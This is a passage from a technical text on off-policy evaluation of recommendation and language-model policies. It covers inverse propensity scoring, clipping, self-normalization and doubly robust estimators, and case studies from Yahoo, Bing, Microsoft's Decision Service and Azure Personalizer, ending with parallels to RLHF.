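They also tested three algorithms that learned as they ran. One showed everyone the most popular article, another showed the most popular article in each of 18 age and gender groups, and the third fitted a separate click model to each article from the visitor's features. Their live click rates were not directly comparable with replay's estimates, because Yahoo's business rules sometimes forced an article into the slot and the log did not record when. So for each day the researchers divided replay's estimate by the live rate.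 If the forced articles lowered every algorithm's click rate by the same proportion, all three should have the same ratio each day.

Over 16 days in May 2009, with about 2 million visits per algorithm per day, the ratios for the two simpler algorithms rose and fell together, and a line fitted to them had a slope of 1.019. In 2010 the researchers compared the personalized algorithm with the most-popular one over 18 days and got a slope of 1.113. They conclude that replay compares algorithms reliably despite business rules. This seems right for the two simple algorithms. But if the second line passes near the origin, replay and live traffic disagreed by around 11 percent on how the personalized algorithm compares with the simple one, which is about the size of the improvement attributed to visitor features in the 2010 experiment. Li and colleagues mention delays in updating the models and time-outs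 in fetching a visitor's features as possible causes. A replay includes neither, and missing features would hurt a personalized algorithm most.

### Inverse propensity scoring

Few sites want to show random articles to millions of people. Replay can handle a log with unequal probabilities by discarding extra visits until the articles are evenly represented, but this wastes even more data. Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) instead keeps every matching visit and weights it. The idea comes from survey statistics, where Horvitz and Thompson published it in 1952.

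Let $\mu(a \mid x)$ be the probability that the logging policy takes action $a$ in context $x$, and $\pi(a \mid x)$ the same probability for the new policy. The value of the new policy is its average reward. Multiplying and dividing by $\mu$ gives

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, r(x,a) = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_a \mu(a \mid x)\, \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\mu(a \mid x)}\, r(x,a)$$

The right-hand side is an average over the actions of the logging policy, and the log is a sample of exactly those. With $n$ logged visits, the estimate is therefore

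$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{p_i}\, r_i$$

where $p_i = \mu(a_i \mid x_i)$ is the propensity, the probability with which the logging policy took the recorded action. The fraction is called an importance weight. If the new policy always picks a single action, the weight is $1/p_i$ when that action matches the log and zero otherwise. An action that the logging policy took one time in ten counts ten times, to stand in for the nine visits on which it took something else.

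For the formula to work, the logging policy must have some chance of taking every action that the new policy would take, and the propensities must be right. The simplest way to get them right is to record them when each action is chosen. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, a 2015 paper on learning from such logs, assumes that every entry holds a context, an action, a reward and a propensity.

Suppose a site logs 1,000 visits while showing article A with probability 0.9 and article B with probability 0.1.

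| Policy | Showings | Clicks | IPS estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 900 | 45 | (45 / 0.9) / 1,000 = 0.050 | 0.007 |
| Always B | 100 | 8 | (8 / 0.1) / 1,000 = 0.080 | 0.028 |

B's estimated value is 60 percent higher than A's, but the log has too few visits to show that B is better. For clicks, the variance of each visit's contribution is $V/p - V^2$, so B's small propensity makes its standard error four times as large as A's. The difference between the two estimates is 0.030, with a standard error of 0.029. A difference of this size would reach two standard errors with about 3,800 visits split the same way.

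The same log can be used to evaluate other policies. A policy that shows each article half the time has an estimated value of 0.065, and if the log includes visitors' ages, one can evaluate showing B only to teenagers. These policies can be chosen after the data is collected, and Microsoft's Decision Service later used this property to monitor policies in real time.

Small propensities make the estimate less reliable. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016), which studies display advertising logs, gives the rough rule that the estimate's variance grows with the range of the inverse propensities. For banners with four or more products, some inverse propensities were so large compared with the number of samples that the usual confidence interval formulas probably did not apply.

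### Clipping and self-normalization

The obvious remedy is to cap the weights, which is called clipping. If the site caps every weight at 5, B's clicks count five times instead of ten. B's standard error falls by half, to 0.014, but so does its estimate, to 0.040. A's weights are only 1.11, so its estimate stays at 0.050 and A now appears to be the better article. Clipping makes B's estimate less noisy but biases it downward, because reducing the weights on rewards that are never negative can only lower the estimate.

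Bottou and colleagues use that known direction. They drop every visit whose weight exceeds a limit, which they set at the fifth-largest weight in the data, and then calculate how much the dropped visits could have contributed. If rewards lie between 0 and $M$, the missing part is at most $M$ times the share of the new policy's choices that fall in the dropped region. This distinguishes uncertainty due to sample size, which more of the same data would reduce, from uncertainty due to a lack of exploration, which calls for randomizing more widely. In the example, dropping all visits with weights above 5 would leave no data on B, and the calculation would correctly allow any click rate from 0 to 1.

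Self-normalization divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of visits. This changes nothing in the table, because both happen to be 1,000. But suppose chance had given B 110 showings and 9 clicks. Plain IPS would estimate 0.090, partly because B had more showings than expected. The self-normalized estimate would be $9/110$, or 0.082. The benefit is greater when rewards are high. If everyone who saw B clicked, plain IPS would estimate an impossible click rate of 1.1, while the self-normalized estimate would be 1.

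The self-normalized estimate is slightly biased in small samples, but the bias normally shrinks as data accumulate. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) reports that self-normalization worked better in practice than clipping. It goes wrong where the logging policy did not explore, as Bottou and colleagues warn. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes a case in which the logging policy drew its settings from a limited range. A new policy that moves outside that range gives the logged data small weights. The estimate is divided by the sum of these weights, so it rises as the policy moves further from the settings in the log.

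A useful check is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of visit $i$. For always-B in the example it is 100, the number of times that B was shown. The 2020 paper recommends rejecting any estimate for which it is below 1 percent of the log.

### The doubly robust estimator

Another approach, which uses no weights, is to fit a model $\hat r(x,a)$ to the log, predict the reward of each action the new policy would take, and average the predictions. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, call this the direct method. It has little variance, but the model may be biased. The model fits best where the logging policy supplied the most data, which may not be where the new policy acts. In Hsu's example, the direct method would value the sports article for adults at the default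 of 0.5, even though every adult would have clicked on it.

Dudík and colleagues combine the two approaches in the doubly robust estimator. It starts from the model's prediction and uses IPS to correct the model's errors:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ \hat r\big(x_i, \pi(x_i)\big) + \frac{\mathbf{1}\{a_i = \pi(x_i)\}}{\hat p_i} \big(r_i - \hat r(x_i, a_i)\big) \right]$$

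Here $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the new policy's action matches the logged action and 0 otherwise, and $\hat p_i$ is the recorded or estimated propensity. Suppose article B from the earlier example has a true click rate of 0.08.

- The model predicts 0.06, which is too low, and the propensity of 0.1 is right. The model expected 6 clicks in 100 showings and there were 8. The two extra clicks count ten times each, which adds 0.020, and the estimate is 0.080.
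- The model correctly predicts 0.08, but someone has recorded the propensity as 0.2. The model expected 8 clicks and there were 8. The correction is zero whatever the propensity, and the estimate is again 0.080.
- Both are wrong. The two extra clicks now count only five times each, which adds 0.010, and the estimate is 0.070.

With the wrong propensity, plain IPS would give 0.040. The bias of the doubly robust estimator is the average product of the model's error and the relative error in the propensity, so it is zero if either error is zero and small if both are small. In the last case, the model is 25 percent too low and the propensity is off by half, so the estimate is 12.5 percent too low.

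The estimator also reduces variance, because the large weights multiply the model's errors instead of the full rewards. It cannot remove the randomness of the clicks, which accounts for most of the variance for article B, so the imperfect model would lower the standard error only from 0.0282 to 0.0272.

Dudík and colleagues tested the three methods on nine standard classification data sets, which they turned into bandit problems by revealing the outcome of only one random guess per example. The direct method misjudged a classifier's error rate by between 6 and 28 percentage points. The other two had almost no bias, and the doubly robust estimator had a smaller typical error than IPS on seven of the nine sets. Its advantage over IPS was greater in training new classifiers than in evaluating old ones. On one set, a classifier trained with IPS estimates misclassified 64 percent of new examples,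 compared with 9 percent for one trained with doubly robust estimates. In a test on visits to an Internet portal, the doubly robust estimator's error averaged 13.6 percent lower than that of IPS.

### Counterfactual questions in an ad auction

Engineers at Bing wanted to know how the ad system would have performed if they had changed one of its settings, such as the reserve, which is the minimum score an ad needs for a prominent place above the search results. Bottou and colleagues show how easily ordinary logs can mislead. When they split pages into two halves by the second ad's predicted click rate, that ad did worse in both halves if the ad above it had a high predicted click rate. In the combined data the pattern reversed, and the second ad got clicks on 7.5 percent of pages when the ad above it had a high predicted click rate and on 6.2 percent when it had a low one. The likely reason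 for the reversal is that people who search with a purchase in mind click more on every ad.

Deliberate randomization avoids this. For five weeks, Bing multiplied the reserves on each page in the experiment by a random number, which averaged 1 and usually lay between 0.52 and 1.74. The multiplier serves as the action and its probability density as the propensity. From 22 million pages, the researchers estimated the number of prominent ads, clicks and revenue per page for a range of other reserves. They checked the estimates against a second group of the same size with reserves about 18 percent lower, and the measurements matched closely. The randomization itself had little effect. Pages with it had slightly more prominent ads than pages without it, and clicks and revenue did not differ significantly.

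Users see only the list of ads, not the multiplier used to produce it, and many multipliers produce the same list. The researchers therefore reweighted the same data, weighting each page by how much more or less often the new settings would produce its list. These weights varied less than weights based on the multiplier, and the estimates remained accurate for reserves much further from the original ones.

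All these estimates assume that advertisers' bids stay the same. If Bing permanently lowered its reserve prices, advertisers would revise their bids, and no log from the old system contains the revised bids. Their response is also hard to measure in a live test. Users are easy to divide into two groups, but each auction involves several advertisers, so the advertisers can't be cleanly divided at the same time.

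Bottou and colleagues propose a partial solution for small changes. They assume that each advertiser has already settled on the bid that maximizes the value of its clicks minus their cost. If a slightly higher bid would bring 10 more clicks for an extra $12, a click must be worth about $1.20 to that advertiser. Bing could not randomize the bids, because advertisers would then pay prices based on bids they had not made. But an ad's score is its bid times its predicted click rate, so randomly changing the prediction has the same effect on which ads appear as changing the bid. Once the value of a click to each active advertiser is known, a set of equations shows how their bids would shift after a small change to the scoring. The calculation leaves out advertisers whose ads rarely appear and those who might have joined the auction. Bottou and colleagues also acknowledge that they had not yet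 carried out the full program.

### Why the weights explode for long replies

A language model seems ideal for IPS, because it computes the probability of every token it writes. In principle, a developer could reuse ratings of an old model's replies to evaluate a new model. The probability of a reply is the product of its token probabilities, so its importance weight is a product as well:

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

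Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the reply, and $y_{<t}$ is the reply text before it. If the new model makes each of 100 tokens 10 percent more likely, the weight is $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800. If it makes each of them 10 percent less likely, the weight is about 0.00003. Even a 1 percent increase per token gives a weight of about 21,000 after 1,000 tokens.

The weights average 1 over all the replies that the old model might write, so when some are in the thousands, most of the others must be close to zero. A typical log has none of the huge weights, which makes the estimate far too low. Occasionally a log includes one, and the estimate is far too high. If 999 replies had a weight of 1 and one had a weight of 13,800, the effective sample size would be 1.15. Clipping would throw away the replies most typical of the new model, and self-normalization would return little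 more than the rating of a single reply. Algorithms that train on slightly outdated replies have the same product in their weights, and *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) notes that they usually correct token by token instead.

The doubly robust estimator does not solve the problem either. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) prove in *OTROPE* that when nearly all the weights are close to zero, its correction term almost disappears and the reward model's errors remain.

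### Fresh replies, and the bias that comes back

A news site cannot rerun a visit, but a developer can easily run a new language model on last week's prompt. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) describe in *Causal Judge Evaluation* how this changes off-policy evaluation, which usually assumes that one cannot run the new policy. With language models, text is cheap to generate and reliable judgments are expensive. RLHF takes advantage of that cheap text. OpenAI judged InstructGPT on fresh replies, using the reward model during training and raters afterward.

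Having new raters judge replies makes importance weights unnecessary, but it means paying for judgments on every new model. Scoring fresh replies with a reward model instead is a form of the direct method. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) draws the same parallel. The reward model's scores have the direct method's bias, because the reward model learned from an earlier model's replies and may be wrong about kinds of replies it has not seen.

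Landesberg and Narayan compared the options on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models. The old policy was a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The four other policies were a copy of it, a larger Llama model, the original with different instructions, and a version told to be unhelpful. A small, cheap language model judged every reply. The study treated more expensive judgments from GPT-5 as the truth, so it does not show how well any method predicts human opinion.

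With only the old model's replies, self-normalized IPS ranked 38 percent of policy pairs correctly, which is worse than chance. Landesberg and Narayan then smoothed the weights, which raised the effective sample size from below 1 percent of the log to above 80 percent, but accuracy rose only to 47 percent. They ranked 94 percent of pairs correctly by scoring fresh replies with the cheap judge, calibrated on a sample of GPT-5's judgments. Adding weighted data from the old log in a doubly robust estimate did not improve on this.

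The weights failed for two reasons. First, the propensities were unreliable. The copy should have had the same token probabilities as the original, and so an effective sample size of 100 percent, but recomputing the probabilities afterward gave 26 percent. Second, for the policies that did differ from the original, only 19 to 49 percent of the old replies were typical of the new policy, and smoothing the weights cannot supply replies that the old model did not write.

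The unhelpful version shows the bias of the direct method. The calibrated judge overrated its replies by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers found the error by comparing the judge's scores with some of GPT-5's judgments of those replies. They recommend 50 to 200 such expensive judgments for each new policy. The doubly robust estimator makes the same kind of correction, but this one needs no importance weights because it uses the new policy's own replies. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a 2025 paper from Meta, describes a related check that compares the predictions of a reward model built on users' own reactions with the results of past live tests.

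### Attempts to reuse old ratings

Some researchers still use ratings of an old model to evaluate a new one, and most of them avoid computing a weight for the exact text. Bhargava and colleagues assume that each prompt has a short list of possible replies, though a real chat assistant has no such list. They took 500 prompts with seven existing replies each, treated the small language model Phi-3 as the logging policy, and estimated the value of mixtures of Phi-3 and Llama 3. Plain IPS did worst even with so few replies. When raters ranked more than two replies, the best method ignored the order in which the old model had listed them, because a rater's preferences depend only on which replies are listed. Bing's weighting by what the user sees relies on the same simplification.

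Xiang and colleagues extend the idea to free text by weighting replies according to their meaning. Two models almost never produce exactly the same text, but they can give the same answer in different words. The researchers turn each prompt and reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. They then weight the old, rated replies to resemble the new model's unrated ones as closely as possible. Apart from some smoothing, this amounts to matching each new reply with the nearest old one. The estimate is the average score that automatic judges give the new replies, plus the weighted average of those judges' errors on the old replies.

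They tested this on human preferences from Chatbot Arena by estimating how often a model's replies beat those of a group of opponents. The table gives the average error in the estimated win rate. The judges were small language models in every row except the last.

| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weights alone | 0.414 | 0.272 |
| Doubly robust | 0.088 | 0.065 |
| Judges with an unweighted correction | 0.086 | 0.075 |
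| Weights by meaning (OTROPE) | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| A single large judge, no correction | 0.153 | 0.228 |

An error of 5 percentage points for GPT-4 is small enough to tell a strong model from a weak one but may be too large to compare successive versions of the same model. The method also works only if replies with similar embeddings have similar judging errors. At Bing, two settings that produced the same list of ads were identical to the user, but two replies that differ only in one wrong figure may have nearly the same embedding even though a careful rater would judge them differently. The comparison with importance weights is also a little unfair, because the token probabilities were unavailable and the researchers had to estimate the ratios with a classifier.

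For agents that act over many steps, *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) returns to simulation. It trains a model of the agent's surroundings on old records and runs the new agent inside it. This requires no importance weights but brings back the modeling errors that replay had avoided.

IPS remains practical when there are few possible actions. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025) treats the choice of prompt as the action and leaves the wording of the reply to the language model, so it needs only the propensity of choosing one prompt from a limited set. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) applies the same approach to a deployed health coach, evaluating decisions such as whether to use a tool. Heavy tool use had the highest average reward in the logs, but the estimates suggest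 that it harmed users who knew little about health but were confident in managing it, both on objective measures and in their own ratings. The coach had not logged its propensities, so the researchers reconstructed them from its behavior, and they warn that errors in this step may have biased the results.

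## Microsoft's Decision Service: the full loop in production

The researchers who had to reconstruct the health coach's propensities faced a common problem. Engineers at Microsoft repeatedly saw logs in which the probabilities were wrong, the features had changed since the decision, or the clicks had gone missing. They also knew of several failed attempts at learning continuously from users, which nobody had published. In 2016 they released the Decision Service, a general-purpose system that runs the whole cycle of a contextual bandit, from choosing an action to putting a retrained policy into use. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016) describe it in *A Multiworld Testing Decision Service*, which they later revised as *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*. (This is Alekh Agarwal of Microsoft, not Deepak Agarwal of Yahoo.)

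The best-documented deployment is on MSN, Microsoft's news site, whose home page has tens of millions of users and receives thousands of requests per second. MSN's editors choose and rank a pool of articles, usually a few dozen. Earlier attempts to beat their ranking with machine learning had failed.

### One page view on MSN

Suppose a logged-in reader opens the home page at 9:00. The site has a record of her age, her location and the topics of stories she has clicked on. The editors have picked 20 articles, each with features that describe its topic. The context totals about 1,000 features per article.

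MSN's own server holds a copy of the current policy, so it can make the decision in about 0.2 milliseconds without calling another machine. It uses epsilon-greedy exploration. In 67 percent of decisions, it gives the top slot to the policy's first choice, and in the other 33 percent, to an article drawn at random from all 20. The first choice therefore has a propensity of $0.67 + 0.33/20 = 0.6865$, and each of the others 0.0165. Suppose the random draw picks an article about gardening. The server puts it in the top slot and fills the other slots according to the policy.

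Randomizing a third of the choices is a lot. But editors have approved every article in the pool, so showing a random one probably does less harm than showing a random pick from several hundred advertisements.

The server logs the decision immediately, before anything can change it, by sending the context, the action and the propensity under a key unique to this page view. Forty seconds later the reader clicks on the gardening article, and her browser reports the click under the same key. A program called the join service matches the two messages to produce the complete record $(x_t, a_t, r_t, p_t)$ of context, action, reward and propensity.

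The join service holds every record for 10 minutes after the decision, even if a click arrives sooner. If no click has arrived by then, it enters a reward of 0. A reader who doesn't click sends no message, so waiting is the only way to recognize a non-click. If clicks went straight to the learning algorithm while non-clicks waited, every record of a new article in its first 10 minutes would be a click, and the algorithm would overestimate how often readers click it. But waiting means that a reader who clicks after the 10 minutes are up counts as a non-click, and that at 1,000 page views per second the service has to hold about 600,000 unfinished records.

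At 9:10 the record reaches the learner, which runs an open-source program called Vowpal Wabbit. The program uses online learning, adjusting the policy slightly after each record instead of refitting it to the whole log. It treats the record as a classification problem in which each possible answer has its own payoff, calculated by IPS. A click with a propensity of 0.0165 counts as about 61 clicks for the gardening article and none for the other 19. The program then shifts the weights of a linear model toward showing similar articles to similar readers. Each update is very noisy but right on average. One processor core handled 2,000 MSN records a second, enough for more than 100 million a day.

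MSN's servers get a new model every five minutes, so the gardening click begins to affect other people's pages between 9:10 and 9:15. Nearly all of this delay is deliberate. When the researchers cut the waiting times to a minimum, a policy updated with an interaction was ready 7.3 seconds after the interaction ended.

### How one log can test a billion policies

The usual way to compare policies is an A/B test, which gives each policy its own share of the visitors, so testing 1,000 policies would split the traffic into 1,000 parts. With IPS, each record counts toward the estimate of every policy that would have made the same choice, so a single page view can help evaluate thousands of policies. Agarwal and colleagues call this multiworld testing. They describe a realistic case in which the data needed for 21 A/B tests is enough to evaluate a billion policies.

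This is possible because large errors in an average are exponentially rare. Let $N$ be the number of page views and $p_{\min}$ the smallest probability with which the logging policy takes any action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the chance that the estimate for one policy is off by more than $w$ is roughly $e^{-p_{\min} N w^2 / C}$, where $C$ is a small constant. The chance that at least one of $K$ estimates is off by that much is at most $K$ times as large. Setting this total equal to $\delta$, say 5 percent, and solving for the margin of error gives

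$$w = \sqrt{\frac{C}{p_{\min} N} \log \frac{K}{\delta}}$$

The number of policies appears only inside the logarithm. Going from a thousand policies to a billion therefore takes about 2.4 times as many page views for the same margin of error, while an A/B test would need at least a million times as many.

The disadvantage is the factor $p_{\min}$, which is 0.0165 in the example, so in the worst case a log has to be 61 times as long as a live test of a single policy. By this formula, an A/B test needs less data for comparing up to about 60 policies, although evaluating a policy that mostly agrees with the one already running takes much less data than the worst case. If the site stopped exploring, $p_{\min}$ would be zero, and no amount of traffic would make up for it.

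The team built a dashboard that shows such estimates in real time. In a demonstration on MSN data, it compared the learned policy with policies that always show the editors' first, second or third choice, using estimates about 10 seconds old. An operator could use these estimates to withdraw a policy that performed worse than a safe alternative, and several customers planned automatic alerts. The same logs support offline experiments. Complex, a publisher that used the service, started with epsilon-greedy exploration. It then evaluated other settings on its log, without further live tests, and found several that were estimated to bring more clicks, including a different exploration algorithm and a different learning rate. A site can also change its definition of reward afterward, provided it logged the necessary observations.

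In rare cases, a new policy can be evaluated from logs that contain no randomness. Microsoft's cloud-computing service, Azure, used to wait 10 minutes for an unresponsive virtual machine before moving its work to another computer. If the records show that a machine recovered after four minutes, one can calculate how much time would have been lost by giving up after two. The researchers estimated from such records that a contextual policy would waste 19 percent less time. But once that policy is running, it will sometimes give up immediately, and the records won't show when the machine would have recovered, so evaluation depends on logged randomness again.

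### Results and what they are compared with

| Application | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MSN, "Slate" section | Editors' ranking | CTR up more than 25% |
| MSN, "Panel" section | Editors' ranking | CTR up 5.3% |
| Complex, articles and videos | Editors' ranking | CTR up more than 30% |
| TrackRevenue, landing pages for ads | Bandit without context | 18% improvement |

The MSN figures come from live A/B tests, which for the Slate lasted two weeks. The Panel gets ten times as much traffic as the Slate, so if their click rates are similar, the Panel's smaller percentage gain means about twice as many additional clicks. After the tests, MSN made the system the default for all logged-in users in early 2016. Agarwal and Langford wrote in 2017 that clicks on MSN had risen by 26 percent, but that figure appears to describe the Slate, not the whole page. Sessions per user and session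 length held steady or improved.

Complex had only about 35,000 events a day. Its daily improvement over the editors ranged from 7 to 112 percent, compared with 18 to 55 percent on MSN, and much of that wider range is probably due to chance. A small site also learns more slowly. As a rule of thumb, Agarwal and colleagues recommend that a site collect far more clicks before conditions change than the number of actions times the number of features. With 20 articles and 1,000 features, that means many more than 20,000 clicks. MSN can collect them within hours, but at a click rate of 5 percent Complex would need more than 11 days.

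TrackRevenue chose which web page people saw after clicking on an advertisement, and its reward was revenue. Its earlier system was an epsilon-greedy bandit that ignored context. The new one used context but had much the same structure, so the 18 percent gain measures the value of context fairly directly. The comparison with editors on MSN, however, combines several changes, including personalization, faster reaction to clicks and exploration.

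### What happens when the log is wrong

The Decision Service's developers attribute much of its value to the errors it prevents. They estimated the damage from these errors by inserting faults into a day of MSN data. They trained policies on a random 80 percent of the day's records, in chronological order, and tested them on the other 20 percent. With correct data, a policy's estimated performance in training was within 5 percent of its estimated performance in the test. The table shows how many times larger the training estimate was after each fault.

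| Fault | How they simulated it | Training estimate relative to test |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards arrive unevenly | Moved clicks on the top two articles ahead of the rest | 1.3 times |
| Wrong propensity | Overrode 10% of the chosen actions | 3.0 times |
| Decision used as a feature | Marked which article the system had chosen | 8.7 times |
| Changed feature | Reset 20% of browsing histories | 1.2 times |
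| Missing feature | Removed readers' demographics | 2.4 times |

The worst fault, and an easy one to commit, is to store the chosen article's identity along with the other features. The log contains clicks only for articles that the system chose, so having been chosen becomes an excellent predictor of clicks. But that predictor is useless when the policy makes its next decision, because no article has been chosen yet.

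Wrong propensities often come from people overriding the system. Suppose an editor replaces the randomly drawn gardening article with breaking news, and the log records the news story with the gardening article's propensity of 0.0165. Each click on the news story then counts about 61 times, although the editor was certain to show it.

In the first row, the learner trains early on the clicks on the two most popular articles and then on a long run of other data, which gradually overrides what it learned about how good those articles were. The damage was greater (1.7 times) with a constant learning rate like the one Complex used. The size of each error depends on how severe the researchers made the fault, but they had encountered all four recording faults in practice.

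*Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues, 2019) describes how Microsoft used parts of the Decision Service in its automated help system. The bandit decided whether to offer a solution immediately, ask a clarifying question or give up, and the main reward was whether the user said the solution had helped. At first, many hand-written rules could bypass the bandit or change its decision afterward. Even if the log recorded the final action, its probability was hard to work out.

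The team reversed the order so that rules that must never be broken first determine which actions are allowed, and the bandit then chooses among those actions. For example, a user who asks for a human agent must get one. Most of the other rules turned out to be the original developers' guesses, such as preferring scripted dialogues to support articles. The team could use these as a starting policy and correct them using data.

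Errors also become much easier to find if engineers can rerun a decision exactly. The Decision Service generates its random numbers from each page view's unique key and an identifier for the application. It also saves which model made the decision and the order in which the learner processed the records. The team once used this to diagnose a poorly performing MSN model. After ruling out their own components one by one, they found a bug in Vowpal Wabbit that had reset the allowed range of predictions to one that did not fit the actual rewards.

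Reproducible randomness also helped users of the support bot. Someone who repeats a question to try the second suggestion expects to see the same suggestions again, so the bot's random seed depends on the user.

### How fast the loop needs to run

Agarwal and colleagues tested how quickly a news policy goes out of date. They trained a policy on one day of MSN data, stopped updating it, and estimated its CTR on the next two days. Compared with a policy trained on the same day's data, its estimated CTR was 73 percent as high on day 2 and 46 percent as high on day 3.

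These are offline estimates from a single three-day period, but the loss is large enough that it would cancel the whole gain over the editors. In a separate experiment, the researchers ran a full day's log through the learner. The policy overtook the editors' ranking after about 65,000 page views, around a minute of traffic at 1,000 per second, and finished the day an estimated 42 percent ahead. If the fresh policy on day 2 was also 42 percent ahead, the day-old policy would have beaten the editors by only 4 percent. On day 3 it would have been 35 percent behind them.

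Nightly retraining would be too slow for MSN, because the policy would be a day old by the end of each day. Frequent updates alone would not be enough either, since most online algorithms respond less to new data as they accumulate records. MSN resets its learning rate each day so that the policy can keep adapting as the news changes.

The support bot's loop is slower than MSN's because solutions to printer problems stay useful longer than news stories, and because the team's deep learning models are harder to update one record at a time than MSN's linear model. The bot's logging policy stays fixed between scheduled updates, which may be daily, and each new version learns from the logs of several earlier ones. A dashboard compares each candidate with the current policy, and the candidate replaces it if preset conditions are met or a person approves the change.

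Slow updates make the choice of exploration method more important, because engineers have to judge a candidate policy from old data before deploying it. The support bot began with epsilon-greedy exploration. Karampatziakis and colleagues calculate that with 20 actions and 10 percent exploration, a log of 100,000 decisions can have an effective sample size of only 1,000 for a policy that agrees with the logging policy half the time. They switched to probabilities that decrease with an action's initial rank, so the bot tried plausible alternatives more often than absurd ones. Their estimates became much more precise, even though the new scheme did not measure uncertainty.

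### From research project to Azure Personalizer

The Decision Service was open source, and customers could install it in a Microsoft cloud account within minutes. *The Multiworld Testing Decision Service*, the announcement on Langford's blog, puts the basic cost at about $0.20 an hour. Microsoft (2017) then announced a simpler commercial version, the Custom Decision Service. Microsoft Research's *Real World Reinforcement Learning* describes that version as a successful research pilot that became Azure Personalizer, which the company introduced as a preview in May 2019.

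At the launch, Coll reported in *A deep dive into what's new with Azure Cognitive Services* that Personalizer had raised engagement on Xbox by 40 percent. The post does not define engagement or give the baseline, so the figure is hard to compare with those from MSN.

Personalizer later added an "apprentice mode" for customers who were reluctant to expose their users to an untrained policy. In this mode, the service learns to imitate the customer's existing system by observing its decisions, while users still see only that system's choices. Once the imitation is good enough, the customer can let Personalizer make the decisions and learn from rewards. Microsoft's *Personalizer frequently asked questions* advises customers to expect a match of 60 to 80 percent and explains that Personalizer can never do better than the existing system while in apprentice mode.

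The same page says that customers could not create new Personalizer resources after September 20, 2023, and that Microsoft would retire the service on October 1, 2026. Microsoft's *Ending Support in 2026* lists the same retirement date, and Bissett (2026), in *Azure Retires 20+ Services and APIs This September*, confirmed in late August that it was still on the schedule. The date has passed, but these sources establish only the plan, not that Microsoft switched the service off that day. Microsoft's product page is not reliable evidence either, because it was still advertising Personalizer in 2026, long after the company had stopped accepting new customers.

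Microsoft gave no reason for the decision at the time, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft is retiring several Azure AI Services*, which speculates that the company wanted to concentrate on more strategic products. Two other services, Anomaly Detector and Metrics Advisor, had the same retirement date, and neither chooses actions for users. This suggests that Microsoft was reducing its product range more than judging contextual bandits. A reply in Microsoft Q&A's *Alternative to Azure Personalizer AI service* directs customers to the reinforcement learning tools in Azure Machine Learning, where they would have to build more of the loop themselves.

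### RLHF's slower loop

InstructGPT's training had the same four steps, with contractors' rankings in place of clicks. OpenAI could have repeated the cycle, but most of its comparisons came from models trained only on demonstrations. A news site run this way would collect most of its clicks under its first policy, use them to train a better one, and then stop training.

There were good reasons for the slower pace. MSN's feedback arrives free within minutes, and its linear model takes milliseconds to update. Ranking replies takes a paid contractor's time, and training a language model takes far more computation. Agarwal and Langford had warned in 2017 about the cost of hiring people to label data, and they doubted that labelers could guess what a user wants. In their example, the right exercise recommendation may depend on how badly the user slept. They proposed learning from whether the user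 accepts the recommendation, so that feedback arrives as people use the system.

RLHF's data also go out of date, but for a different reason. On MSN, the articles and readers' interests change from day to day. Standards for a good summary or a clear explanation change much less, so last month's comparisons still help in judging the replies that the contractor read. But training changes the model, which may then write new kinds of replies that the reward model misjudges. Fresh comparisons of the new model's replies would fix this, much as fresh page views keep MSN's policy current.

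The loop can run much faster than InstructGPT's. Google DeepMind's exploration experiment updated both the reward model and the language model after every 64 prompts, although it used a model as the rater, which removed the slowest step. Cursor, an AI code editor, has retrained models on its users' reactions within hours.

### Propensities, seeds and fallbacks in RLHF

Like the Decision Service, PPO needs propensities. It usually makes several updates from one batch of replies, and after the first update the model differs slightly from the one that wrote them. PPO therefore divides each token's current probability by its probability when the reply was written, which is the same ratio that IPS uses. Training software has to keep the original probabilities at least until it has finished with the batch.

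A standard reward model learns from the prompt, the replies and the human ranking of them. It does not use the probability of each reply, so a developer can build a good reward model from a log that is useless for IPS. Recomputing the probabilities later may not work, as Landesberg and Narayan found with two identical copies of a model. For long replies, exploding weights would still be a problem even with exact propensities.

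The same experiment shows why RLHF has trouble with exact reruns. The Decision Service needs to reproduce one draw from a short list of probabilities, whereas a language model makes a draw for every token, and each draw changes the text the next one depends on. A developer can save the random seed and model version, but small numerical differences between runs may still change one token and then everything after it. Saving the full text and its token probabilities is a more dependable record of what happened, although it doesn't let engineers repeat the decision under slightly different conditions.

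A new Decision Service customer supplies a default action or policy as a fallback until the first trained model is ready. InstructGPT's counterpart was the model trained on demonstrations, and the KL penalty kept the later model close to it. Apprentice mode is a closer parallel, because it and InstructGPT both begin by imitating an existing source of acceptable behavior and only then learn from rewards. Imitation gives both systems a safe start but no way to discover something better.

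Unlike the fallback on MSN, however, the KL penalty acts only during training. A developer can return to an earlier model if a new one turns out badly, but has to notice the problem first. On MSN, the log from the running policy also provides a continuous estimate of how the editors' ranking would do with the same readers. A chat assistant's log can't provide this estimate for the previous model, because that model would have written different replies. To get one, the developer has to keep the old model running for some users, or have it answer the same prompts and pay for new judgments.

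## What a click measures and what it misses

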